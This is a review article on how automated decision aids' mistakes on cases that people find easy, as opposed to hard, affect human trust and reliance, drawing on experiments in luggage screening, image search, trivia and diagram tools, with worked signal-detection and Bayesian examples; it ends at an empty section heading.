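# Machine errors on cases people find easy, and what they do to trust

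## What counts as an easy error?

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation or an alert but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include software that marks suspicious patches on mammograms and a chatbot that someone asks for advice before making up their own mind. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how the mistakes these systems make affect people's trust. One claim, which psychologists tested with target-detection aids in 2006, is that mistakes on cases people find easy damage trust more than mistakes on cases people find hard, even when the machine makes the same number of mistakes overall.

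Two hypothetical aids each check the same 100 luggage scans for weapons and get 90 right. One fails on ten scans that everybody gets right, such as a rifle lying flat in an otherwise empty bag. The other fails on ten that most people also get wrong, such as a thin blade edge-on behind a laptop. If an airport planned to use one of them with no human check, and every mistake were equally harmful, these figures would give it no reason to prefer either.

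When a human inspector also checks the scans, the aid that fails on the easy ones may even be the better choice. She will spot the rifle without help, and the aid will flag the blades she overlooks. The aid that fails on the hard scans will tend to overlook the same blades she does.

People who think worse of the aid that missed the rifle probably take the mistake as a sign of a more general problem. Someone who sees a machine overlook a rifle may wonder what else it overlooks, and may stop following its advice on the other 99 scans.

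Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people often abandon an algorithm after they see it err, even when it forecasts better than they do. Current AI systems can make mistakes on easy tasks because their skills are uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe models that do breakthrough work in mathematics and programming but occasionally fail elementary tasks.

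### Easy for whom?

The human difficulty of a case is the share of people who get it wrong. An easy error is a machine's mistake on an easy case, one that nearly everyone gets right. A hard error is a machine's mistake on a case of high human difficulty. "Easy" here means easy for people, and the case may still be hard for the machine.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured a problem's difficulty for humans as the percentage of people who answered it incorrectly. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, to adults recruited online, who earned five cents per correct answer. On average, 41.5 people answered each problem. Difficulty ranged from 0 to 92 percent, with a median of 24 percent.

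At the hard end of that scale, someone who guesses blindly among four or five options will be wrong 75 or 80 percent of the time, so if 92 percent of people fail a problem, one of the wrong answers must be attracting them. At the easy end, a few dozen answers cannot establish that a problem is easy for everybody. If 7 percent of all people would fail it, there is still about a one-in-twenty chance that nobody in a group of 41 would.

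The figure also applies only to the people who were measured. A chest X-ray that most members of the public would misread may be easy for a radiologist, so if a radiologist is using the aid, other radiologists are the sensible group to measure.

Other researchers define ease without counting failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI tool that drew diagrams from written prompts, and treated the simplest diagrams as easy. An easy diagram was a chain of three boxes, and a hard one had seven boxes with a fork in the chain. They checked this against participants' estimates of how many attempts they would need to get each diagram from the tool, which generally rose with complexity. This is a reasonable check, but it measures how hard a task looks, and people can misjudge difficulty.

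Kelly and colleagues chose the tasks in their benchmark partly for "shock value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. This makes sense for a benchmark of embarrassing failures. It would suit an experiment on trust less well, because surprise at the failure is one of the reactions such an experiment is meant to measure.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude that the machine will perform well. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the machine's advice, handing it a task or paying to use it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that set much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See (2004) describe how trust can lead to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

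Circumstances often keep operators from using an aid they trust. They may have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance. Operators can rely on automation too much, which researchers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

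Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire or by asking for perceived accuracy, the share of cases a person thinks the machine got right. Perceived accuracy can be far from the true figure. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search images for a letter T with the help of a simulated aid that was right between 50 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the group. Afterwards, 68 of the 208 participants picked the correct figure for the aid's accuracy, 98 guessed too low and 42 guessed too high.

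Measuring reliance requires watching what people do, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that reliance differs from the trust people report. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students trusted AI answers less than those of human teaching assistants but relied on the AI more, because it was available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched a statistical model at work were about equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, but most of the time they bet their bonus on the human. In the diagram experiment of Anthis and colleagues, easy errors lowered people's expectations of how much AI would help them, but did not significantly lower what they would pay to use the tool.

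Trust scores can still be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, reports that a trust questionnaire with only three items predicted people's intention to rely on an AI application. But intention comes one step before action in Lee and See's chain, so a finding that easy errors lower trust does not show whether people stop using the machine.

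How often people agree with an aid is also an incomplete measure of reliance, particularly on easy cases. An inspector who sees the rifle herself will report it whatever the aid advises, so her agreement is almost no evidence that she relies on the aid. One remedy is to have people answer before they see the advice and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found step-by-step designs in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed. The review also distinguishes reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate aid will do well on average but will also accept every one of its errors.

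### Misses and false alarms

Many experiments on automated aids use detection tasks, in which a person decides whether a target is present. In a typical one, from Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, participants saw a simulated radar image for one second, received an aid's assessment of whether it contained an enemy target, and then decided for themselves.

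In such a task, an aid can miss a target that is there or give a false alarm by reporting one that is not. Matzen and colleagues' aid drew a blue box around any shape it classed as a T, among distractors that looked like an L. Leaving a real T unboxed was a miss, and boxing an L in an image with no T was a false alarm. The aid could also make both errors in the same image by boxing an L and leaving the real T unmarked.

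Misses and false alarms can each be easy or hard. Failing to flag a rifle in an empty bag is an easy miss, and flagging a hairbrush that nobody would take for a weapon is an easy false alarm. The two may affect users differently, since many false alarms give a person reason to ignore the aid's alerts, while many misses give her reason to search the image herself even when there is no alert. Some researchers therefore use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" only for taking no action when there is no alert, though reliance in the broader sense covers both. An experiment that compares easy misses with hard false alarms could not show whether its result came from how easy the errors were or from their type.

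### Cost, frequency and visibility

People can also confuse how easy a case is with how much an error on it matters. The rifle is easy to spot and dangerous to miss, while a misspelt name in a draft invitation is just as easy to spot but hardly matters. If people react strongly to the missed rifle, they may be reacting mostly to the thought of a rifle on an aeroplane, and very little to how plainly it showed on the scan. Researchers can separate the two by changing the stakes while keeping the cases the same. Matzen and colleagues did something close to this by showing the same images but telling some participants that images with a target mattered most and others that images without one did. This change had relatively little effect on how well people caught false alarms.

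Frequency is how many errors the aid makes. The two luggage aids were designed to have the same frequency, but real systems rarely match this way. An aid that fails on hard cases and some easy ones will usually make more errors than one that fails only on hard cases, and people may rate it lower for that reason alone. Anthis and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the number of errors. Each participant saw ten diagrams with one, three or five errors among them. For each number, one group saw the errors on the simplest diagrams and another saw them on the most complex.

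Visibility, or how readily the user notices that the aid has erred, is the hardest of these to separate from ease. A person who knows the right answer can usually see that the machine is wrong, but even an error that is easy to check can go unnoticed. In the letter-search task, false alarms were very easy to check because a box marked the letter in question. Participants caught nearly all of them when the aid was often wrong, but significantly fewer when it was right 95 percent of the time, apparently because some had stopped looking inside the box. Missed targets, which nothing on the screen marked, went unnoticed far more often.

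People can also trust one aid more than another just because its errors are harder to notice, without judging what the errors imply about its competence. In the luggage example, suppose the inspector gets all ten easy scans right, three of the ten hard ones, and all of the remaining 80. Both aids are right on 90 of the 100 scans, but nobody tells her the correct answers, so she scores each aid by how often its verdict matches her own. The aid that fails on the easy scans differs from her on all ten of them and on the seven hard scans she gets wrong, so it looks 83 percent accurate to her. The aid that fails on the hard scans differs from her only on the three she gets right, so it looks 97 percent accurate.

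An experimenter can remove most of this distortion by telling people the correct answer after each case. The letter-search participants got no such feedback, but the forecasters in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the real outcome after each practice forecast. Anthis and colleagues went further and showed their participants a summary with the percentage of errors before asking them to bid to use the tool.

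## What did the first experiments on automated aids find?

Lee and Moray (1992) ran an early experiment on how much trust people lose in a machine when it fails. Their participants spent three days running a simulated pasteurisation plant, with two pumps and a heater that they could leave on automatic or control by hand, and rated their trust after every trial. In two trials, a pump failed to respond properly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, report that trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault. Both failures were pump faults, so the experiment could not show whether some kinds of failure reduce trust more than others.

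*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, reports two studies in which participants looked for a target with the help of an automated aid. In Study 1 the aid sometimes missed targets, on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others.

Participants who saw the aid miss easy cases trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall.

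The disagreement on difficult trials matters most. On an easy trial, a person can see the answer for herself and safely overrule a wrong aid, but on a difficult one she needs the help. An aid that missed only easy targets made no misses on the difficult trials, so when its users disagreed with it there, they were rejecting good advice. The other group's aid missed targets on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they still did better.

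In the luggage example, the aid that failed on easy scans seemed more useful to a human inspector, but that is true only if she keeps using its advice after it has missed the rifle.

### What a lower decision criterion means

Madhavan and colleagues linked the poorer performance to a downward shift in the participants' decision criterion, a term from signal detection theory, which describes mathematically how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is unclear. Images with a target show more evidence of one on average, but some empty images look more suspicious than some that contain a target. The viewer answers "target" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. If the criterion shifts downward, she answers "target" on weaker evidence.

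The criterion is separate from sensitivity, which is how well she can tell the two kinds of image apart. Researchers write sensitivity as d′ and measure it as the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread around them. In *Effects of Sensitivity, Criterion Shifts, and Subjective Confidence*, Madhavan and Gonzalez examined both measures in 24 people who did a luggage-screening task.

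Suppose a viewer with a d′ of 1 looks at 200 difficult images, half of which contain a target. If she sets her criterion halfway between the averages for images with and without a target, she will find about 69 of the 100 targets and raise 31 false alarms, for 138 right answers. If she lowers it by half a unit, she will find 84 targets but raise 50 false alarms, for 134 right answers. That is slightly worse if all errors count the same, but an airport might prefer it, since missing a weapon is far worse than rechecking a harmless bag.

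A viewer with a good aid should move her criterion from image to image, asking for less evidence when the aid reports a target and more when it reports none. When half the images contain targets, the criterion that yields the most right answers is d′/2 − ln(L)/d′, measured from the average of the empty images. L is the probability of the aid's verdict when a target is present, divided by its probability when no target is present. For an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, L is 9 after "target" and 1/9 after "no target". A viewer who believes the same aid is right only 60 percent of the time will use 1.5 and 1/1.5 instead, so she will move her criterion much less.

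The same loss of trust in the aid lowers her accuracy more on difficult images than on easy ones. If her d′ on difficult images is 1 and her errors are unrelated to the aid's, she will be right 69 percent of the time alone, 90 percent if she weighs the advice correctly, and 79 percent if she underrates the aid, which is 11 points lower than with correct weighing. On easy images, with a d′ of 3, the three figures are 93, 97 and 95 percent, so underrating the aid lowers her accuracy by only 2 points.

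This also suggests how misses could lower a viewer's criterion. A viewer who trusts the aid raises her criterion when it reports no target. After seeing it miss obvious targets, she may stop raising it, and will then answer "target" on images where she would earlier have accepted the aid's report.

### Errors on both kinds of trial

In Study 2, Madhavan and colleagues varied whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms, and whether it erred only on difficult trials or on easy ones too. Participants who saw errors on easy trials again trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials and did worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

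This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in Study 1, because the participants who saw errors on easy trials also saw errors on difficult ones. If their aid made more errors in total, they had good reason to trust it less, whether or not easy errors reduce trust more than difficult ones. If instead each aid made ten errors, with one making all ten on difficult trials and the other making five on difficult trials and five on easy ones, the second aid would have been more accurate on difficult trials, and its users should have disagreed with it less on those trials.

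Study 2 is evidence about ease in particular only if the totals matched, as they did in Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment. Study 1 also needs equal totals, but at least neither of its groups saw both kinds of miss.

The result for false alarms is a little surprising. If people corrected only for the fault they had seen, false alarms should make them more sceptical of the aid's alerts. They would then raise their criterion, wanting more evidence before answering "target". If the criterion went down after false alarms too, it was probably because people had lost confidence in the aid in general.

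Other researchers have found that the type of error does matter. *Type of automation failure*, a study from Georgia Tech, found that false alarms lowered trust in automated decision aids significantly more than misses did. This may be because people in the letter-search task caught false alarms far more readily than misses. A similar difference may have affected the 2006 results, since people in the easy-error groups may have noticed more of their aid's mistakes than the other groups did, even if the aids made equally many.

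Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators specifically what the automation cannot do, so they can better judge when the aid is more accurate than they are.

### Trust rated after every trial

The 2006 studies compared groups of people who had used different aids. Yang and colleagues instead tracked each person's trust from trial to trial, so they could examine how much a single failure lowers trust and whether it lowers trust more when the person could have managed without the aid.

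The researchers recruited 75 adults with an average age of 23. Participants first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a task meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 recognition trials that followed, they saw two pictures, picked the one they thought they had seen before, and rated their confidence. An aid then recommended left or right, and they made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to points from 0 to 100.

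The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was right. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could tell whether the aid had been right once they learned whether their own final choice was correct.

Yang and colleagues grouped the trials by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong, and calculated the average change in trust for each combination. They left out two combinations that hardly ever occurred.

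| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Bad advice lowered trust two to three times as much as good advice raised it, even in the 70 percent group, where the aid failed on 12 of the 40 trials. Trust in the pasteurisation plant had also risen slowly and fallen steeply.

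Yang and colleagues compared the first two rows to test whether a failure lowers trust more when the person could do the task alone. The aid and the final answer were wrong in both rows, which differed only in whether the participant's first answer was right. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the first answer was right and by 4.2 when it was wrong. This difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only marginally significant (p = .07).

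The participants in the first row had also been talked out of a correct answer, so the extra 0.8 points may reflect resentment of the advice as well as doubt about it. When participants started with the right answer and stuck to it, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust by only 3.7 points, less than it did for people who had been wrong throughout. Yang and colleagues found that trust falls significantly more after a failure when the final answer is wrong than when it is right (p = .01). So someone who sees the aid fail on a case she got right by herself may lose little trust if she ignores the advice, because the failure does no harm.

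The experiment tests the easy-error claim only indirectly, because Yang and colleagues did not vary how hard the pictures were to recognise. They took a correct first answer as a sign that the person could do the item. Someone guessing between two pictures will be right half the time, so many of the items that people got right alone were probably not easy for them. That would tend to hide part of any real difference between failures on easy and hard items, and may be one reason the difference they found was so small.

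Advice had a clearer effect on trust when the person could not manage the case alone. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong first answer and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p < .001). This suggests that people do take account of their own ability when they judge a machine.

The number of failures still mattered much more than which ones they were. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 points in the 70 percent group and 81.6 in the 90 percent group, a gap of 25 points. If each of the 12 failures in the 70 percent group had lowered trust by an extra 0.8 points, the extra drop would have totaled less than 10 points.

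### Two experiments from 2025

Researchers still cite the 2006 result, often in experiments that vary both an aid's accuracy and the task's difficulty. Two of these experiments, both from 2025, cannot settle the easy-error claim, although they look at first like tests of it.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses. The shapes closest to the boundary between the two were difficult, and the others were easy. The students worked with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, with one that was right 50 percent of the time, and without an aid. In the first experiment each condition had its own session, and in the second the conditions came in random order. Each experiment had 36 participants, who each did 1,200 trials.

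The better aid helped on difficult shapes, though only by one or two percentage points in the first experiment, and it did not help on easy ones. Wrong advice also did more harm on difficult shapes. In the first experiment, accuracy was 8 points lower after wrong advice than after right advice on difficult shapes, and 4 points lower on easy ones. These figures leave out four people who were wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave them wrong advice on difficult shapes. They were probably the participants who followed the aid most closely, so the actual harm may have been larger.

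Zhang and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score from response times. If F(t) is the share of responses that people have given by time t, the score is ln F(t) without advice divided by ln F(t) with advice. A score above 1 means that the advice sped people up, and a score below 1 means that it slowed them down. For example, if after half a second people have answered 50 percent of the trials without advice and 60 percent of those with it, the score is about 1.36. In the first experiment, the only scores reliably below 1 came from wrong advice on easy shapes, with both aids.

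None of this measures trust. Zhang and colleagues mention the easy-error claim in their introduction, citing the 2006 paper and Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), and suggest that people notice failures more on easy tasks. All of their own participants saw wrong advice on both easy and difficult shapes, so there was no comparison group that saw errors only on difficult shapes.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid that recommended turning left or right. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between how much people said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it was 0.45. Differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in how often they followed it.

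Their second experiment had 56 students and sorted the problems by difficulty. A problem was difficult if the ships would pass very close to each other without a manoeuvre, because it was then hard to tell which way to turn. Participants followed the aid on 80.6 percent of easy problems, 73.4 percent of moderate ones and 64.3 percent of difficult ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more as the problems got harder.

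Part of the reason is that the aid was worse on harder problems. To make it realistic, the researchers had it give wrong advice on 41 percent of the difficult problems, 27 percent of the moderate ones and none of the easy ones. Participants noticed some of these errors and followed the aid less often when it was wrong. But Pharmer and colleagues found that people followed even correct advice slightly less on difficult problems than on moderate ones.

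An aid that errs only on hard problems behaves as most people would expect. That makes sense for a realistic simulation, but it doesn't test how errors on easy problems affect trust. Testing that would have required a second group of students whose aid made the same number of errors on the easy problems.

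## Why would one easy error say so much about a machine?

In the first of the two 2006 studies by Madhavan and colleagues, people who saw an aid miss easy targets also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it missed nothing. They seem to have treated the easy misses as evidence about how the aid would do on difficult targets.

The people using the aid may have taken the misses as a sign that it had low ability. They may have expected it to be nearly perfect, or they may have noticed easy misses when they would have overlooked hard ones. Or they may have decided that an aid that fails where they succeed could not help them. All of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when an easy error should reduce trust more than a hard one.

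### A sign of low ability

Dreyfuss and Raux worked out the first of these ideas mathematically, drawing on item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate students' proficiency from their answers. In their ability model, a person or machine has a single underlying ability in a domain, such as school mathematics, and every task has a difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

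The model also assumes that some individual results are more diagnostic than others, meaning that they better distinguish a capable machine from a weak one. Failure on an easy task is more diagnostic than failure on a hard one because capable machines rarely fail easy tasks. Success is more diagnostic on a hard task, since weak machines rarely manage it.

A common formula in item response theory gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))). Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance is 50 percent when they are equal. A task's difficulty rises with the share of people who get it wrong, though the two are different measures. A person of ability 0 fails 12 percent of the time at difficulty −2 and 88 percent at difficulty 2.

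Suppose a luggage inspector thinks the aid she is trying out is equally likely to be capable (ability 2) or weak (ability 0), and then she sees it fail once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is capable is now the capable aid's failure rate divided by the sum of the two failure rates.

| Difficulty of the failed task | Capable aid fails | Weak aid fails | Probability that the aid is capable |
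|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 13% |
| 0 | 11.9% | 50% | 19% |
| 2 (hard) | 50% | 88.1% | 36% |

An easy error takes her from 50 percent to 13, while a hard error takes her only to 36. Three hard errors in a row would leave her at 15 percent, still slightly higher than after one easy error.

This works because the ratio of the capable aid's failure rate to the weak aid's rises with difficulty, here from 0.15 to 0.57. Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality in reverse, so that the ratio falls, which appears to be a mistake. Their prediction about failures follows only if the ratio rises, as it does under the formula above, which they cite as fitting their assumptions.

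Under these numbers, the weak aid is never more than 7.4 times as likely to fail as the capable one, however easy the task. A single failure, even an absurd one, therefore cannot lower the inspector's estimate of the chance that the aid is capable below 12 percent.

The model also implies that the inspector should learn from successes, which weakens it as an explanation of the easy-error effect. One success on the hard task would raise her confidence in the aid from 50 percent to 81 percent, while one on the easy task would raise it only to 53 percent. If she sees the aid solve one task and fail the other, she ends up at 39 percent, whichever one it failed.

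With this formula, her estimate depends only on how many tasks in a given set the aid got right, not on which ones. The two luggage aids from the opening example got the same number right, so an inspector who knew all the answers and weighed them correctly should think them equally able.

So the model explains why one easy error, on its own, should lower trust more than one hard error. It does not by itself explain why people would prefer an aid that makes ten hard errors to one that makes ten easy errors. For that, people would have to give too little credit for successes on hard tasks, or easy tasks would have to separate capable machines from weak ones more sharply than hard tasks do. The first is plausible, since good advice raised trust much less than bad advice lowered it in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, everyone watched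 attempts at the same ten diagrams, so someone who weighed the whole record correctly would have bid the same for either tool, and the bids did not differ significantly.

If people infer ability from errors, an easy error should make them doubt the machine on every task in the same domain, including hard tasks that it has never failed. The disagreement on difficult trials in the 2006 study seems to fit this prediction. The same reasoning should apply to people, since a human colleague who misses a rifle also gives evidence of low ability.

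Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, examined how far such doubts spread from one subject to another. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system, and two thirds of them then learned the true scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems' accuracy to the other people's in each subject.

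Participants thought the AI was better at some subjects than others. A statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each subject fitted their estimates better than a model with only one. But they expected the AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even though the real scores showed no such difference. When they saw the scores of a poor AI system, they lowered their estimates for it in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it. They apparently took a bad result in one subject as evidence that the AI was worse at the others.

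The trivia experiment suggests that people draw wider conclusions from a machine's failure than from a person's, though it did not compare easy errors with hard ones. Those conclusions probably have limits. Dreyfuss and Raux cite evidence that people carry conclusions about a language model from mathematics to physics, but not to literature.

### Easy for whom, again

The inspector in the example knew how difficult each task was for the aid. In practice she will know at best how difficult it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term human projection for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for a machine. They write the difficulty that a person perceives as a weighted average:

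perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × the machine's own difficulty

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A person with a λ of 1 judges the machine entirely by what people find hard, while one with a λ of 0 knows exactly what is hard for the machine.

Now suppose that both tasks have a difficulty of 0 for the aid, but people find one easy (−2) and the other hard (2). An inspector who knows this should end up at 19 percent after either failure. If she projects fully, she will end up at 13 percent after the easy error and 36 percent after the hard one. With a λ of one half, the figures are 15 and 27 percent.

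Projection therefore makes her 6 points too harsh on the easy error and 17 points too lenient on the hard one. With these numbers, most of the gap comes from her excusing a failure that she should have held against the aid. This is easy to overlook because people usually describe the effect as an overreaction to silly mistakes.

Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from a model of a person with limited knowledge. She starts with a somewhat uncertain guess that a task is as difficult for the machine as for people. She then gets a noisy signal of the machine's true difficulty, perhaps from a little experience with it. If σ_H is the spread of her initial uncertainty and σ_s is the spread of the noise, Bayes' rule gives λ = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_H²). So λ is one half when the spreads are equal and four fifths when σ_s is twice σ_H.

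On this account, projection is a sensible response to ignorance. People project less when they have a lot of experience with the machine, because they get better signals, and more when they are convinced that machines resemble people. The derivation simplifies by assuming that a person treats her best guess about a task's difficulty for the machine as certain. A more careful person would allow that a task she finds trivial might be very hard for the machine, and would judge it a little less harshly for failing.

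Dreyfuss and Raux also limit their model to tasks ranging from those almost everybody solves to those where ability begins to matter. They note that the pattern would reverse for tasks so hard that even very able people and machines always fail.

People seem to project human difficulty onto AI systems, but less than onto other people. In Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment, estimates of ChatGPT's chance of success fell as problems got harder for people, though less steeply than estimates for a person. The trivia experiment points to weaker projection. Kelly and colleagues compared models of how participants' views of themselves shaped their estimates of others. For another person, the best model assumed that he or she found the same questions hard as the participant did and differed only in ability, which is pure projection. For an AI system, a model that left out the participant's own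 difficulties did slightly better.

Participants who never learned the true scores showed the same difference. When they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimates for the other person but gave the AI about the same score as before. But each set mixed 12 questions, so difficulty could vary much less between sets than between single problems, which made the test less likely to detect projection.

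Projection affects more than trust in a single aid, because it can also lead a firm to use AI for all of its tasks or for none of them. It can be tested as an explanation of the easy-error effect. If it is correct, people who learn that a machine's failures are unrelated to what people find hard should stop treating easy errors as worse than hard ones, even if they still take every error as a sign of low ability.

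### Expecting near perfection

The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) reports that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they have seen it work, an assumption researchers call the perfect automation schema. They start out trusting the machine, and one error is enough to end this blind faith, though they may trust it again if it performs well. People usually look for evidence before they trust a new human colleague, but once they do, they often overlook lapses.

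Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues measured these expectations in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Students were about to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs of terrain, helped by either an automated aid or a previous participant's decisions. Although the researchers told them that their helper was not perfect, the students expected an average of only 14 errors from the machine, but 46 from the person.

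The trivia experiment had a similar result. Participants who never saw the true scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on a set of 12 questions, and another person only 0.8 points above. Among those who did see the scores, the difference shrank quickly over the first four to six sets, but after 16 sets they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

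In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, 43 percent of the estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem were exactly 100 percent, compared with 14 percent of the estimates for a person. But the average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent of problems it solved. People overestimated its chances on the easy problems and underestimated them on the hard ones.

An easy error is more surprising than a hard one only to people who expect the machine to do better on easy cases. If they expected it to be perfect at everything, any error would surprise them equally. In the same data, people did expect more on easy cases, with estimates of about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest. So the explanation from broken expectations also depends on some human projection. But it attributes the loss of trust to the gap between what the person expected and what she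 saw, whatever the error implies about ability.

One way to separate these two explanations is to compare a machine with a person who makes the same easy error. If people lose trust because the error suggests low ability, they should lose trust in both. If they lose trust because they expected near perfection, they should lose more trust in the machine. Another way is to change the expectation by describing the same machine as first-rate to some people and second-rate to others.

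de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, used such descriptions while they recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Their participants watched four algorithms judge whether an arrow pointed left or right. The algorithm showed its choice by lighting a circle on one side of the arrow, so anyone paying attention could see at once whether it was correct. Two of the algorithms were right 90 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent of the time. Within each pair, the researchers attributed one to the world's best programmers and the other to low-grade ones. Participants rated their trust in an algorithm after each block of 160 trials.

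The researchers looked at two changes in brain activity that follow an error. The first comes about 0.2 seconds after the algorithm's choice and probably reflects automatic detection. The second comes at about 0.3 seconds and probably reflects awareness of the error. In the 19 people with usable recordings, both responses appeared when the algorithm erred. The second response averaged 6.3 microvolts after errors by algorithms that were 90 percent reliable and 3.6 after errors by those that were 60 percent reliable. It was also larger for algorithms that the participants trusted more (p = .01). The first response did not vary with reliability or trust.

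De Visser and colleagues connect this to the 2006 finding, suggesting that errors on easy tasks also stand out more and so reduce trust more. Their experiment cannot show that, because it varied how often errors occurred, and every case was easy to judge. The larger response also went with higher trust, so the result does not mean that people who react strongly to an error trust the machine less. It fits broken expectations better, since people are less likely to expect an error from an algorithm that is nearly always right. Reliability may account for the whole link between response and trust, because the reliable algorithms had both rarer errors and higher trust ratings.

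The descriptions of the programmers are a more direct test of expectations, and they hardly mattered. An algorithm with a glowing description should have lost extra trust when it turned out to be poor, but it did not. The descriptions made a difference only around the first encounter with each algorithm, after which participants settled on its true reliability. De Visser and colleagues point out that the arrow task left little room for doubt, so a description's effect might last longer where people cannot easily check the machine's work.

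Surprise might also lower reliance without changing how accurate people think a machine is. Anthis and colleagues expected that easy errors would make people less sure where their diagram tool would fail, and that cautious people would therefore pay less for it.

### Which errors people notice

The participants who watched the arrows could hardly overlook an error, but people often miss errors on difficult cases because they don't know the right answer either. For this reason, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) predicted in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* that people would notice fewer of a machine's mistakes as cases got harder to classify, and so would think the machine more accurate.

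Papenmeier and colleagues used sentences from shoppers who wanted either a laptop or a jacket, and the machine had to identify which. If it classifies a request for lots of pockets and a hood as a request for a laptop, the mistake is obvious. If the shopper only wants to buy "a new cheap one", either answer is plausible, and a user has no reason to think the machine is wrong. Similarly, they suggest that someone who sees a machine label a picture of a monastery as a church will probably accept the label.

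In this account, the inspector rated the two equally accurate luggage aids so differently because she was only counting how often each one matched her own verdicts, which doesn't require a theory of ability.

Memory may add to this. Papenmeier and colleagues mention the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An inspector who sees the aid miss a rifle in an empty bag will tell her colleagues, and she may recall it months later when someone asks how good the aid is. She is unlikely to remember that it missed a blurred shape behind a laptop, even if she later learned that the shape was a blade.

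The two parts of this explanation have different remedies. If people don't notice hard errors, telling them the correct answer after every case should close the gap, because hard errors then become as obvious as easy ones. If the problem is memory, answers after each case may not be enough, but an accurate tally of the aid's results should help if people see it when they decide. Someone who takes easy errors as a sign of low ability, and gives hard successes too little credit, would trust the aid less even with the tally in front of her.

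Anthis and colleagues gave their participants such a tally, and they think easy and hard errors were about equally noticeable in their experiment. If so, a difference in visibility should not have affected the bids. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a tool whose hard errors are difficult to spot, which is more common outside the laboratory.

Feedback on outcomes might even reverse the effect, so that hard errors reduce trust in an aid more than easy ones do. Hard errors are more likely to lead a person to a wrong final answer, and Yang and colleagues found that such failures reduced trust more.

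### Comparing the machine with oneself

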